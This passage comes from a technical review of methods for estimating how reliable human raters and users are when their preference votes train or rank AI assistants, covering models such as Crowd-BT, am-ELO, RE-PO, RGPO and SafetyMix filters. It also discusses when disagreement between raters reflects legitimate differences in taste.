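How much these models help depends on how bad the votes are. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested several of them on a dataset in which 4,091 crowdworkers made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older. The researchers checked the resulting rankings against the true ages. Plain Bradley-Terry ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly, Crowd-BT 79.17%, and the researchers' own version of the sensitivity model 79.21%. The people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, which left little to correct. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, Crowd-BT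 raised accuracy from 68.0% to 70.0%.

The differences between the models grew when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data, who made up as much as 44% of all workers. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side and some deliberately chose the wrong face. The sensitivity models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley-Terry got much worse. Developers may therefore get most of the benefit by removing obvious spammers first.

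### Voters on Chatbot Arena

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the sensitivity model to people who compare chatbots. Chatbot Arena ranks language models with a version of the Elo system from chess, which is based on the Bradley-Terry formula and treats all voters alike. *am-ELO* gives each voter an ability θ, which corresponds to β, and estimates it together with the models' scores.

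The researchers started with 33,000 conversations from 13,000 internet addresses. Because estimates from a few votes are unstable, they dropped everyone with fewer than 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 votes on 20 models. The method therefore gave no reliability estimate for more than 99% of the voters. The remaining people didn't need to judge the same answers, because the method scored whole models and their votes overlapped enough across the 20 models to be compared.

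The gain was small. The ability to predict votes rose from 0.750 to 0.758 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a reported spread of about 0.007 on each figure. Liu and colleagues also altered some voters' choices to see whether *am-ELO* would detect them, and it did with an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of at least 0.9. However, even the alteration they call "random" always replaced a vote for the winner with a tie or a vote for the loser. Such a voter is systematically wrong and gets a negative ability. A real user who clicks at random would have an ability near zero and be much harder to tell from a mediocre one.

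A high ability estimate here means that a person's votes fit the overall ranking. Someone who mostly asks for poems, and correctly finds that a lower-ranked model writes better ones, would get a low estimate. The researchers acknowledge that their measure mainly captures how well a person tells models apart and how consistently they vote with others.

### Reliability estimates in the training of an assistant

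Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, built Crowd-BT into DPO and three similar training methods. Let q be the probability, according to the assistant in training, that the answer a person chose really is the better one. The E-step computes the probability that the vote is correct:

w = qη / (qη + (1 − q)(1 − η))

The M-step trains the assistant with a weight of w on the vote and 1 − w on its opposite, and sets each person's η to the average w of their votes. Under Cao and colleagues' formula, w is always larger than q for anyone with an η above 0.5, so even a vote with a low w still trains the assistant toward that vote, only more weakly. Their claim that a low w flips the direction of training is therefore wrong for these people.

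*RE-PO* tested its method on MultiPref, a public dataset of preferences from 227 identified people. It evaluated the resulting models with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The method raised that rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model with 7 billion.

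Knowing who voted probably didn't produce these gains. The largest improvement over DPO, from a win rate of 28.5% to 35.5%, came on a dataset with no information about annotators, where the researchers treated all votes as coming from one person. Discounting votes that contradicted the assistant's current estimates produced the improvement there. The win rate reached 35.5% only when η started at 0.9, and was about 31% when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

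*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) returns to full confusion matrices. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), has two stages. The first stage converts each judgment into a vote for A, a vote for B or a tie, then runs the Dawid-Skene algorithm on these votes. RGPO gives each pair its most probable label and drops the pairs labeled as ties. It also gives each person a reliability score qⱼ, the average of the three diagonal entries in their confusion matrix.

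The second stage decides how much each remaining pair counts. RGPO sets aside the tie votes and gives every other voter a share of qⱼ divided by the sum of these voters' scores. If P is the total share of those who chose A, the pair's consistency s and its weight are

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ · (1 + tanh(s/λ)), with λ = 1

Consistency is 1 when the voters are unanimous and 0 when the shares are equal. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and λ sets how quickly. The weight then multiplies the pair's term in the training loss.

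Huang and colleagues used 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, each with four judgments, and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, another public dataset. They compared RGPO with a simple vote on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, under three training methods: DPO; SimPO, which uses no frozen reference model and corrects for length; and IPO, which trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers. Each cell in the table gives the result with a simple vote, then with RGPO. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates in percent, and Arena-Hard scores are win rates on 500 difficult user questions.

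| Data and method | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
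| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO improved all 12 AlpacaEval results and 10 of the 12 Arena-Hard results. The improvements were statistically significant for 8 of the AlpacaEval results and 4 of the Arena-Hard results. Outside SimPO, the AlpacaEval gains range from 0.1 to 3 points. The largest gain, from 6.1% to 26.1%, only partly repaired a failed training run, since Llama scored 36.9% on Arena-Hard before this training.

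The HelpSteer2 results provide little evidence about individual reliability because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. The researchers used each judgment's position in the list, first to sixth, as a stand-in for a person. They point out that scoring habits differ across the six positions, but nothing establishes that each position corresponds to one person.

On MultiPref, most people's reliability scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8. The researchers traced scores below 0.4 mainly to people who had labeled only a few pairs. RGPO treats these people as unreliable even though it has very little data on them. In a product, it would discount feedback from most new users.

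Relabeling and dropping pairs, which is the method's first stage, evidently matters more than weighting them, which is the second. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, the first stage alone raised the AlpacaEval rate from 35.6% to 37.5%, and the second stage added 0.8 points. The second stage without the first reached 35.8% and lowered the Arena-Hard result.

Better labels may not be the reason, though. The first stage labeled 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, against 12% for a simple vote, so RGPO trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. The researchers present the 19% shorter training time as a further advantage, but it matches the reduction in data. To rule out simple filtering as the explanation, they also trained on data without the judgments that people had marked as unsure. RGPO did better, but that filter removed only 4% of judgments. A fairer test would drop as many pairs as RGPO does,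 starting with those where the vote was closest.

### Two questionable choices in RGPO

A pair with a consistency of 0 still gets a weight of 0.5, and a unanimous pair gets 0.88. A pair that splits reliable people evenly therefore has 57% of the influence of a pair they all agree on. For one MultiPref question about how to keep food warm, two people preferred each answer, and RGPO labeled A as the winner. A simple vote would have been a tie, and the pair would have been dropped.

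The experiments nevertheless favor this compressed scale over very unequal weights. Using s itself as the weight, which gives fully contested pairs zero weight, produced an AlpacaEval rate of 35.5%, no better than plain DPO. Those weights were also smaller on average, which weakens training overall, but a version with an average weight of 1 reached only 36.4%. The best AlpacaEval result, 39.1%, came with λ = 3, where weights range only from 0.50 to 0.66. The best Arena-Hard result came with λ = 1.

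The other problem is that RGPO's two stages combine votes by different rules. The label stage multiplies probabilities, as the log-odds formula does, while the weight stage adds up shares in direct proportion to the reliability scores. If three people have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the other two vote against the first, the shares are 43% and 57%. Consistency is then 0.015 and the weight is 0.51, close to the minimum, as if nobody could tell which answer was better. Yet the label stage selects the first person's choice, with a probability of 80% in the two-option case.

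The shares even lean towards the answer that RGPO rejects, but this doesn't affect the weight, because the formula for s gives the same result whichever side is ahead. If a fourth person with a score of 0.6 joins the other two, the label becomes less certain, at 73%, but the weight rises to 0.54 because the vote is more lopsided. A developer could avoid this conflict by computing s from the label's own probability, which would give a weight of 0.64 in the three-person case.

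### What the estimates depend on

Like standard reward modeling, all these models assume one true label per pair or one true score per answer, so they count differences in taste as errors. Huang and colleagues say the hidden preference in their model isn't meant to force a single objectively correct answer, but they treat it as one in their calculations.

They also say that RGPO won't unfairly penalize people who judge ambiguous pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the model they use, which has no term for difficulty, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. Two equally careful people can get different scores because one judged harder pairs.

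Errors also have to be independent. If two people both favor long answers, they will agree with each other more often, and that agreement will raise EM's estimate of their accuracy.

In the sensitivity model, reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, so the votes alone can't show whether a ranking or its reverse is correct. Assuming that most people do better than chance settles this. When Liu and colleagues ran *am-ELO* from five random starting points without a rule to fix the sign, two runs produced one ranking and three produced its exact reverse. Their rule makes the abilities sum to 1, so that they can't all be negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), which trains simulated robots on people's comparisons, starts with every score at zero and equal trust in everyone. The larger group then determines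 the direction of the first updates, and the trust estimates follow. In the paper's simulations, this method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable people were in the majority.

Reliability is harder to estimate when people choose between two options than when they choose among many, because with many options two people are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance. *REALM* (2026) learns one expertise value per annotator while it trains a language model. For annotators with a true value of 0.9, it estimated between 0.81 and 0.99 on four datasets with more than two options. On a two-option dataset it estimated 0.28, although it still ranked the annotators in the right order. Such estimates may be good enough to decide whom to trust more, but not to calculate log-odds weights.

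Finally, people must judge enough of the same answers to show who agrees with whom. Luo and colleagues avoid tracking people by estimating a separate reliability for every comparison, but their model then has at least as many unknowns as votes, so any vote could be treated as a mistake. The method works only if most comparisons are right to begin with. Estimating one reliability per person is safer because it uses all of that person's votes.

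When the number of judgments is fixed, collecting several for the same pair of answers means fewer pairs get judged. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,000 pairs with ten labels each against 50,000 pairs with one label each, in training an AI judge to predict what share of people would prefer an answer. The single labels gave the smaller error, 0.076 against 0.097 for one model. This is weak evidence about people, because the two sets were used with different training methods and the labels came from an AI playing various characters. It does suggest that a company shouldn't collect repeated judgments by default. In a product, the company would also have to make a deliberate effort to get them, because users rarely see the same answers.

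## Estimating reliability when each user judges only their own conversations

In ordinary use of an assistant, nearly every prompt is new and only one person judges the answer. The Dawid-Skene algorithm can't learn who is reliable from such data. If it starts from a majority vote, the only vote on each answer is the majority, so the algorithm rates everyone as perfect, as *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) points out. If it instead starts everyone at an accuracy of 0.7, with two equally likely labels, the E-step gives every vote a 70% chance of being right, the M-step averages those chances for each person, and everyone stays at 0.7.

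The checks companies use on paid raters, such as test questions and repeated items, also fail because users write their own prompts. Most people also give very little feedback. Even on Chatbot Arena, a site that exists to collect votes, 90,051 users cast 243,329 votes, or about 2.7 each (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024).

Researchers have tried two substitutes for a second person's judgment of the same conversation. One is for the developer to choose which models write the answers, so that it knows in advance which answer is likely to be better. The other is to train a model on everyone's labels and have it predict what each label should have been.

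### Answers from a stronger and a weaker model

Cai and Li modify ChatGPT's comparison mode so that a stronger model writes one answer and a weaker model writes the other. An attentive user should usually pick the stronger model's answer, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time.

Let p(x) be the share of all people who would prefer the stronger model's answer to prompt x. The method assumes that user j picks that answer with probability

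½ + ηⱼ(p(x) − ½)

where ηⱼ (eta) is the user's attentiveness. At η = 1 the user chooses as a random member of the population would, and at η = 0 the user tosses a coin. Averaging over the user's prompts gives

P(user j picks the stronger model) = ½ + ηⱼ(μ − ½)

where μ (mu) is the stronger model's average win rate. No prompt or answer appears in this formula, so the developer only has to count how often each user picked the stronger model.

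For one pair of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Cai and Li estimate μ at 0.74. Over 50 choices, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times and a random clicker about 25 times. The random clicker's total has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.25) = 3.5, so the gap is 3.4 standard deviations. Over 5 choices, the expected totals are 3.7 and 2.5, and the gap is about one standard deviation. The gap reaches two standard deviations after 1/(μ − ½)² choices, which is about 17 at μ = 0.74, 100 at μ = 0.6, and 4 or 5 at μ = 0.98.

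The developer doesn't know in advance how many users are attentive, so the method estimates this with EM. The simplest version assumes two kinds of user, casual and attentive, each with its own η. The E-step uses each user's count to compute the probability that the user is casual. The M-step sets the share of casual users to the average of these probabilities and updates the η of each kind:

η = (picks of the stronger model − picks of the weaker model) / ((2μ − 1) × all picks)

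This sum weights each user's picks by the probability that the user belongs to that kind. If μ is 0.74, a group that picked the stronger model 37 times out of 50 gets (37 − 13)/(0.48 × 50) = 1, and a group that picked it 31 times out of 50 gets 0.5.

Suppose that 20% of users are casual, with an η of 0.2, and 80% are attentive, with an η of 0.98, as in one of the paper's simulations. A user who picks the stronger model 37 times out of 50 then has a 99.5% probability of being attentive. That probability is 58% for someone who picks it 31 times and 1% for someone who picks it 25 times.

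Cai and Li suggest keeping a user if there is at least a 95% probability that their attentiveness exceeds a chosen level. In the example, nobody with five choices could pass this test, since picking the stronger model all five times gives a probability of 94.6%. Picking it only twice still gives 59%, because most users are attentive. In their experiments, they instead rank users by estimated attentiveness and keep the top 80%. This avoids discarding everyone, but with five choices per person the ranking would depend mostly on luck.

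Cai and Li prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of users and the number of choices per user both grow. They expect the heavy use of language models to supply enough of both. A popular product has many users, but each of them may not make many choices, particularly when the comparison mode appears only occasionally.

### Results with simulated users

To test the filter, Cai and Li simulated 400 users who made up to 50 choices each. Each simulated user picks the answer that a reward model scores higher with probability η, and otherwise picks at random. Cai and Li used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, either on all the choices or only on those of the top 80% of users. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

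On prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, the filter raised the win rate from 63% to 67% when there were two kinds of user, and from 58% to 64% when attentiveness varied continuously. Across all eight combinations of trained model, dataset and user mix, the gains ranged from 1 to 8 percentage points.

The gain depends on how different the two answering models are:

| Stronger model's win rate (μ) | All users | Top 80% by estimated attentiveness | Filter using true attentiveness |
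| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When μ = 0.5, neither model is stronger, so everyone picks each model about half the time and the counts can't be used to estimate reliability. Keeping 80% of users worked best when most were attentive, but keeping fewer worked better when more of them were casual.

These experiments used only simulated users, who behave exactly as the formula assumes, with the same μ for everyone. This favors the method. The reward model that made the users' careful choices also judged the trained model's answers, so a higher win rate means that training recovered that reward model's preferences. It doesn't show whether real users would prefer the answers.

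The two UltraFeedback gains above also come from a setting where the developer barely needs user feedback. With μ at 0.98, always marking the stronger model's answer as better would match the reward model on 98% of pairs, while the simulated users' match rate works out to only about 88% to 91%. The result at μ = 0.74 is better evidence for the method, because always choosing the stronger model would then be wrong on about a quarter of pairs. With a smaller gap between the models, users also see fewer poor answers, but the developer needs more choices from each user.

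### Why a careful user can look inattentive

The formula contains η and μ only as the product η(μ − ½). A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ = 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. No amount of data on that user can distinguish the two explanations. This is an identification problem, and solving it requires information from outside the data.

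Cai and Li mostly assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest estimating it by having engineers or language experts judge a few tens of pairs. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points for 50 pairs. The error does little harm if the developer only ranks users, because a wrong μ stretches or shrinks everyone's estimated η together. In the paper's simulations, the filter identified the more attentive half of users about equally well whether or not it was given μ.

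Differences in μ between users are more damaging, because they change the ranking. Suppose the stronger model wins 90% of comparisons on code but 60% on poetry. A fully attentive user who asks for poems picks it 60% of the time, and so does a user who asks for code and has an η of 0.25. If the developer uses one μ for both users, they get the same score.

Taste has the same effect even when everyone asks the same questions. Suppose a user reads both answers carefully and likes the weaker model's shorter style. If they pick each model half the time, their estimated η is 0, the same as for a coin toss. If they pick the weaker model 35 times out of 50, the count is 2.8 standard deviations from the average for random clicking, so they are almost certainly paying attention. But the method doesn't allow η to fall below 0, so they still end up at the bottom of the ranking. Someone who always clicks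 the longer answer without reading it will look attentive if the stronger model tends to write more. The method measures how far a user shares the population's preference for one model, which is a fair measure of attentiveness only if careful users mostly agree.

Cai and Li propose three remedies for unequal μ. The first is to group users by what they ask about and estimate μ for each group. In a simulation with 5,000 users in two groups, whose true values were 0.6 and 0.9, EM's estimates moved from a starting guess of 0.51 towards the true values. The researchers gave the algorithm each user's group, which a company would have to infer. The second is to set a plausible range for each user's μ in advance. The third is to have a reward model score both answers to each of the user's prompts and average the predicted win rates. Cai and Li argue that averaging reduces the reward model's errors.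 This is true of random errors, but averaging would not remove a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers. All three remedies can correct for differences in what users ask about, but none detects unusual taste among users who ask about the same things.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings pose a similar identification problem. Suppose 3% of answers on some topic get a thumbs-up and 3% get a thumbs-down. Half the answers may be good, with 6% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users clicking. Or three quarters may be good, with 4% of satisfied users and 12% of dissatisfied users clicking. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) handles this by using rough prior knowledge of how often people click and how much more often they click when dissatisfied. In its experiment on UltraFeedback, it estimated the share of good answers to within 4 to 13 percentage points. That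 may be enough to track a product's overall quality, but it doesn't identify which users are reliable.

### Checking voters against past results

Chatbot Arena also shows answers from two models whose past results the operator knows. Chiang and colleagues use those results to look for anomalous voters, in what they call a first step. For each vote, they compute the share of votes on the same two models, including the new one, that favored the second model at least as much as the new vote did. This share is a p-value, so a small one marks a surprising vote. They then use Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p over all of the user's votes, and flag the user if the total is improbably large. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar voting site for answers about scientific literature, applies the same test at five randomly chosen points in a user's history.

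The test is poor at catching random clicks. When there are only two options, a vote for the stronger model has a p-value of 1 and adds nothing to the total. If the stronger model wins 74% of the time, a vote for the weaker one has a p-value of about 0.26 and adds 2.7. A random clicker therefore adds about 1.35 per vote, below the average of 2 that the test allows for by chance, and would almost never be flagged. Even someone who always voted for the weaker model would need to cast about 50 votes before the test flagged them at the 5% level. Cai and Li's method is more sensitive because it tests specifically for a split close to 50:50.

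### Scoring users by agreement with a model

The other approach, from Khetan and colleagues, trains a model on everyone's labels, treats its predictions as the correct labels, and counts how often each person agrees with them. It then gives more weight to the people who agree more often, retrains the model, and repeats. This requires no special pairs of answers. The model's predictions can replace a second person's label on the same item because the model learns from many people's labels on similar items, where random mistakes tend to cancel out.

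Suppose the model is right with probability m, a person is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability

mp + (1 − m)(1 − p)

If a model is right 80% of the time, a person who is right 90% of the time agrees with it on 74% of items, and a random clicker agrees on 50%. These are the same percentages as in the example with two models, so five labels per person are again too few and fifty are plenty.

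The model also mustn't memorize the labels, or its predictions will match everyone's labels. Khetan and colleagues say it should fit correct labels well and wrong ones badly. They tested the method on image labels from simulated and real workers, and concluded that if workers are good enough, it is best to label as many images as possible once each. Cao and colleagues' RE-PO applies the same principle to preference pairs, using the assistant being trained as the model.

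### The SafetyMix benchmark

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, used agreement with a model to deal with careless or malicious users, whom they call "trolls". Their benchmark, SafetyMix, starts from 30,000 messages that crowdworkers wrote, half of them ordinary and half meant to fool a classifier. Ten percent of the messages are unsafe (offensive, for example). Simulated users supply about ten messages each and label them as safe or unsafe. Each run trains a small classifier on only 200 of these messages and tests it on 1,000 correctly labeled ones.

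In most runs, half the users are "helpers", who label everything correctly, and half are trolls of one type. A standard troll reverses 80% of the labels, and a master troll does the same with difficult messages. A lazy troll labels 80% of messages at random. A safe troll marks everything as safe, and an unsafe troll marks everything as unsafe. A gaslight troll supplies only difficult unsafe messages and marks them all as safe.

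All the main filters begin with cross-validation. The researchers split the data into several parts, train a model on all but one part, and have it predict the labels in the part they left out. Repeating this for each part gives a prediction for every message from a model that never saw its label. The filters differ in how they use these predictions:

- Example removal drops every message whose label the model contradicts.
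- User removal drops everything from a person whose share of contradicted labels exceeds a threshold.
- Combined removal drops the people above the threshold, and then drops the contradicted labels of everyone else.
- The soft score, which the paper calls Soft PURR, is α times the probability that the model gives to the user's label, plus 1 − α times the average of that probability over the user's other messages. Messages with a low score are dropped.

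The table gives the classifier's error rate after each filter. The last column is for a perfect filter, which knows which labels are bad.

| Type of troll | No filter | Example removal | User removal | Combined removal | Soft score | Perfect filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
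| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that filters should consider a user's whole record. The table supports this for combined removal, which was the best or joint best filter against every type of troll except gaslight trolls. It doesn't support judging users by their record alone, since user removal was never better than example removal against trolls who reverse or randomize labels. Most of these trolls label some messages correctly, and removing the user also discards those correct labels.

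Even combined removal discards a lot of good data. Against standard trolls, it caught 83% of the troll examples, but these made up only 54% of what it removed. The filter is worthwhile when half of all users are trolls, but when there are none, it raises the error from 4% to 5%.

The main test case is also easy. If the model is right 80% of the time, it agrees with a helper on about 8 labels out of 10 and with a standard troll on about 3. It agrees with a lazy troll on between 5 and 6, so lazy trolls are much harder to tell from helpers. In a real product, careless users are probably more common than people who reverse their labels.

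Every filter that relied on cross-validation failed against gaslight trolls. The error rose from 21% without a filter to between 28% and 38% with the three filters that use a person's record. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because nobody labels difficult unsafe messages correctly. A model trained on this data learns that these messages are safe, so its predictions match the trolls' labels and conflict with those of some of the helpers. Only 29% of the messages that example removal dropped came from trolls.

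The 38% for user removal is harder to explain. By the paper's count, this filter removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and none of the helpers', which should have lowered the error. The researchers don't discuss the discrepancy, but the tiny training sets may have contributed to it.

### Tests on real users

Ju and colleagues also tried the soft score on conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. Crowdworkers judged whether each of 527 user messages from 81 conversations was a good response. The researchers then scored the messages with an existing safety classifier and combined each score with the average for that person's messages. This identified bad messages better than using each message's score alone. The likely reason, given in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta's report on the chatbot, is that people who behave badly tend to do so repeatedly.

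However, this test didn't involve feedback. It shows that rude or nonsensical messages cluster by person, but someone who writes rude messages may still give honest ratings. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, looked at the ratings themselves. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and had crowdworkers judge the chatbot's replies. In standard conversations, the crowdworkers judged 38.8% of the replies that users had marked as off topic to be good. In adversarial conversations, the figure was 35.6%, so by this measure the complaints there were at least as accurate.

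Likes were less accurate in adversarial conversations, where crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the liked replies, compared with 91.7% in standard ones. Part of that difference arises because the chatbot's replies were worse overall in adversarial conversations. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from these conversations is genuine. A developer who down-weights people's ratings because of how they talk to the assistant would therefore lose useful data.

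The same researchers applied user removal to 94,428 real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained reward models on several sets of labels and tested them on messages about which three crowdworkers had all agreed:

| Training labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All user ratings | 80.7% |
| User ratings after user removal | 82.0% |
| 22,928 crowdworker labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworker labels and filtered user ratings | 89.2% |

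The filter closed about a sixth of the gap between user ratings and crowdworker labels, even though there were about four times as many user ratings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to users, because the test measures agreement with crowdworkers, and some of the gap may reflect what users wanted from the conversation. Still, this is the most direct evidence of how much removing users helps with real feedback. The 1.3-point gain is far smaller than the 8-point gain against standard trolls on SafetyMix, and close to the 1-point gain against safe or unsafe trolls. Real users probably included fewer trolls than the benchmark's 50%, so a filter would have less to fix.

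### How much a single label can reveal

A label that contradicts the model may be wrong, or the model may be. Luo and colleagues work out how well anyone could tell a correct label from a reversed one, even with perfect knowledge of the true scores. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand and the answers' scores differ by d, the lowest possible error rate is

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The best possible guess is wrong 27% of the time with a gap of 1 and 5% of the time with a gap of 3. Finding every reversed label in a dataset of n comparisons requires gaps of about ln n, or roughly 10 for 20,000 comparisons. No method can therefore reliably identify reversed labels on close calls from one label per comparison.

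Real models do worse than this limit. Luo and colleagues reversed 10% to 30% of the labels in 19,852 comparisons and trained a small language model with their method. It flagged 30% to 31% of the reversed labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Combining flags over a person's record would help. At rates of 30% and 12%, a careful user with 50 labels would get about 6 flags, while a user who clicks at random, and so gets half the labels wrong, would get 10 or 11. That gap is two standard deviations, but with 5 labels per user it would be only about 0.6 standard deviations.

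Despite these weak flags, the trained model's answers beat those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels 53% to 55% of the time, while ordinary DPO on the reversed labels won only 35% to 46%. The improvement may have come from trusting all labels a little less, rather than from identifying the wrong ones. PLC-DPO, a rival method, spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels and did about as well, winning 54.0% of the time on average compared with 54.1%. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when none of the labels had been reversed. A better-trained model therefore isn't evidence that a method has found the unreliable feedback.

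### When the model is the one that is wrong

Agreement with a model indicates reliability only while most of the feedback is good. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, points out that a large group of trolls who coordinate their answers would teach the model their own view, and the filter would then remove the helpers. Ilagan proposes going back to having several users label each message, and fitting a model much like Dawid and Skene's. In simulations with 50 users and five labels per message, this method recovered the right labels with high accuracy even when 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, because it can undo the reversal. It failed when the same share of users labeled at random.

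To get this robustness, Ilagan has to assume that most messages are safe, because the votes alone can't show which group is telling the truth. Each user also has to label about 20 messages, including other people's, which raises privacy problems if the messages come from private conversations. A company could reasonably do this for a small sample of feedback, with users' consent, but not for all of it.

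An honest user can also disagree with the model because the user has information the model lacks. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revised answers from real conversations, the AI judge preferred the revisions made without the user's feedback, even though these fixed the user's problem less often. If a developer used such a judge to score reliability, it would give less weight to users who chose the answer that solved their problem. This would do the most harm where the model has the most to learn, because such a filter removes labels that contradict the model's existing predictions. Before dropping a user for disagreeing with a model, a developer should have experts read a sample of the disagreements and check how often the user was right.

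## When disagreement is information rather than error

An expert can check whether an answer about tax law is right, but not whether a birthday poem should rhyme. Most methods for estimating reliability ignore this difference and treat every question as if it had one right answer. The case against using them on questions of taste and values has four steps:

1. Some questions have no single right answer.
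2. People who differ on these questions differ consistently, because of what they like, believe or know.
3. A model that assumes one right answer takes the larger group's view as correct and scores the smaller group as unreliable.
4. Weighting people by these scores therefore removes legitimate views from training.

The first two steps are claims about people that researchers can test, and the third is arithmetic. The fourth applies when the developer is trying to measure what users want, since that includes what a minority wants. If the developer wants factually correct answers, there is no reason to preserve a minority's factual mistakes.

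### From noise to signal

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made an early case that disagreement can be information in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They listed seven "myths" about human labeling, among them that every item has one truth and that disagreement is bad. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible, rather than errors such as slips of attention. Plank objects both to majority votes, which allow only one view per item, and to dropping items with low agreement, which wastes data and can make the model worse. But Plank also lists distinguishing errors from variation as an unsolved problem.

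In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) apply the idea that disagreement is information to the preference data companies use to train assistants. They argue that developers should preserve variation in this data as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), even where it doesn't improve a model's performance. This is a value judgment that no experiment could settle. They accept that some situations need a single decision and suggest following courts, which issue one ruling and record the dissenting opinions. An assistant could similarly give a main answer and mention that many people disagree.

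### How often do people disagree for good reasons?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters preferred different answers, with at least one of them feeling strongly about it, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then classified the causes in a sample of these cases, where one case could have several causes:

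| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long or detailed the answer is | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Facts couldn't resolve most of these differences. However, the researchers assigned the causes based on their own reading of each case, and they agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). The "errors" in the last row are mistakes by the assistant that some raters missed or minded less than others did. The table has no row for raters who clicked the wrong button, so it doesn't show how common that was.

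In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often a prompt has more than one acceptable answer. A language model wrote the prompts, based on recurring topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work. Three models answered each prompt, and 107 of the original 371 prompts remained after filtering. The participants were 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups. For each prompt, three of them marked every answer as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. On those prompts, a method that keeps only one answer would discard another that most of the judges had accepted.

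The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, they would have accepted two or more answers on about 80% of the prompts. So we can't tell from the figure whether they were thoughtfully tolerant or just careless. Their written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

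The experiment also provides little evidence about the second step of the argument. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer to the same prompt. Someone who is happy with either of two answers loses little when training favors one of them. The people with reason to complain are those who reject the answer the majority likes, and the headline figure doesn't count them.

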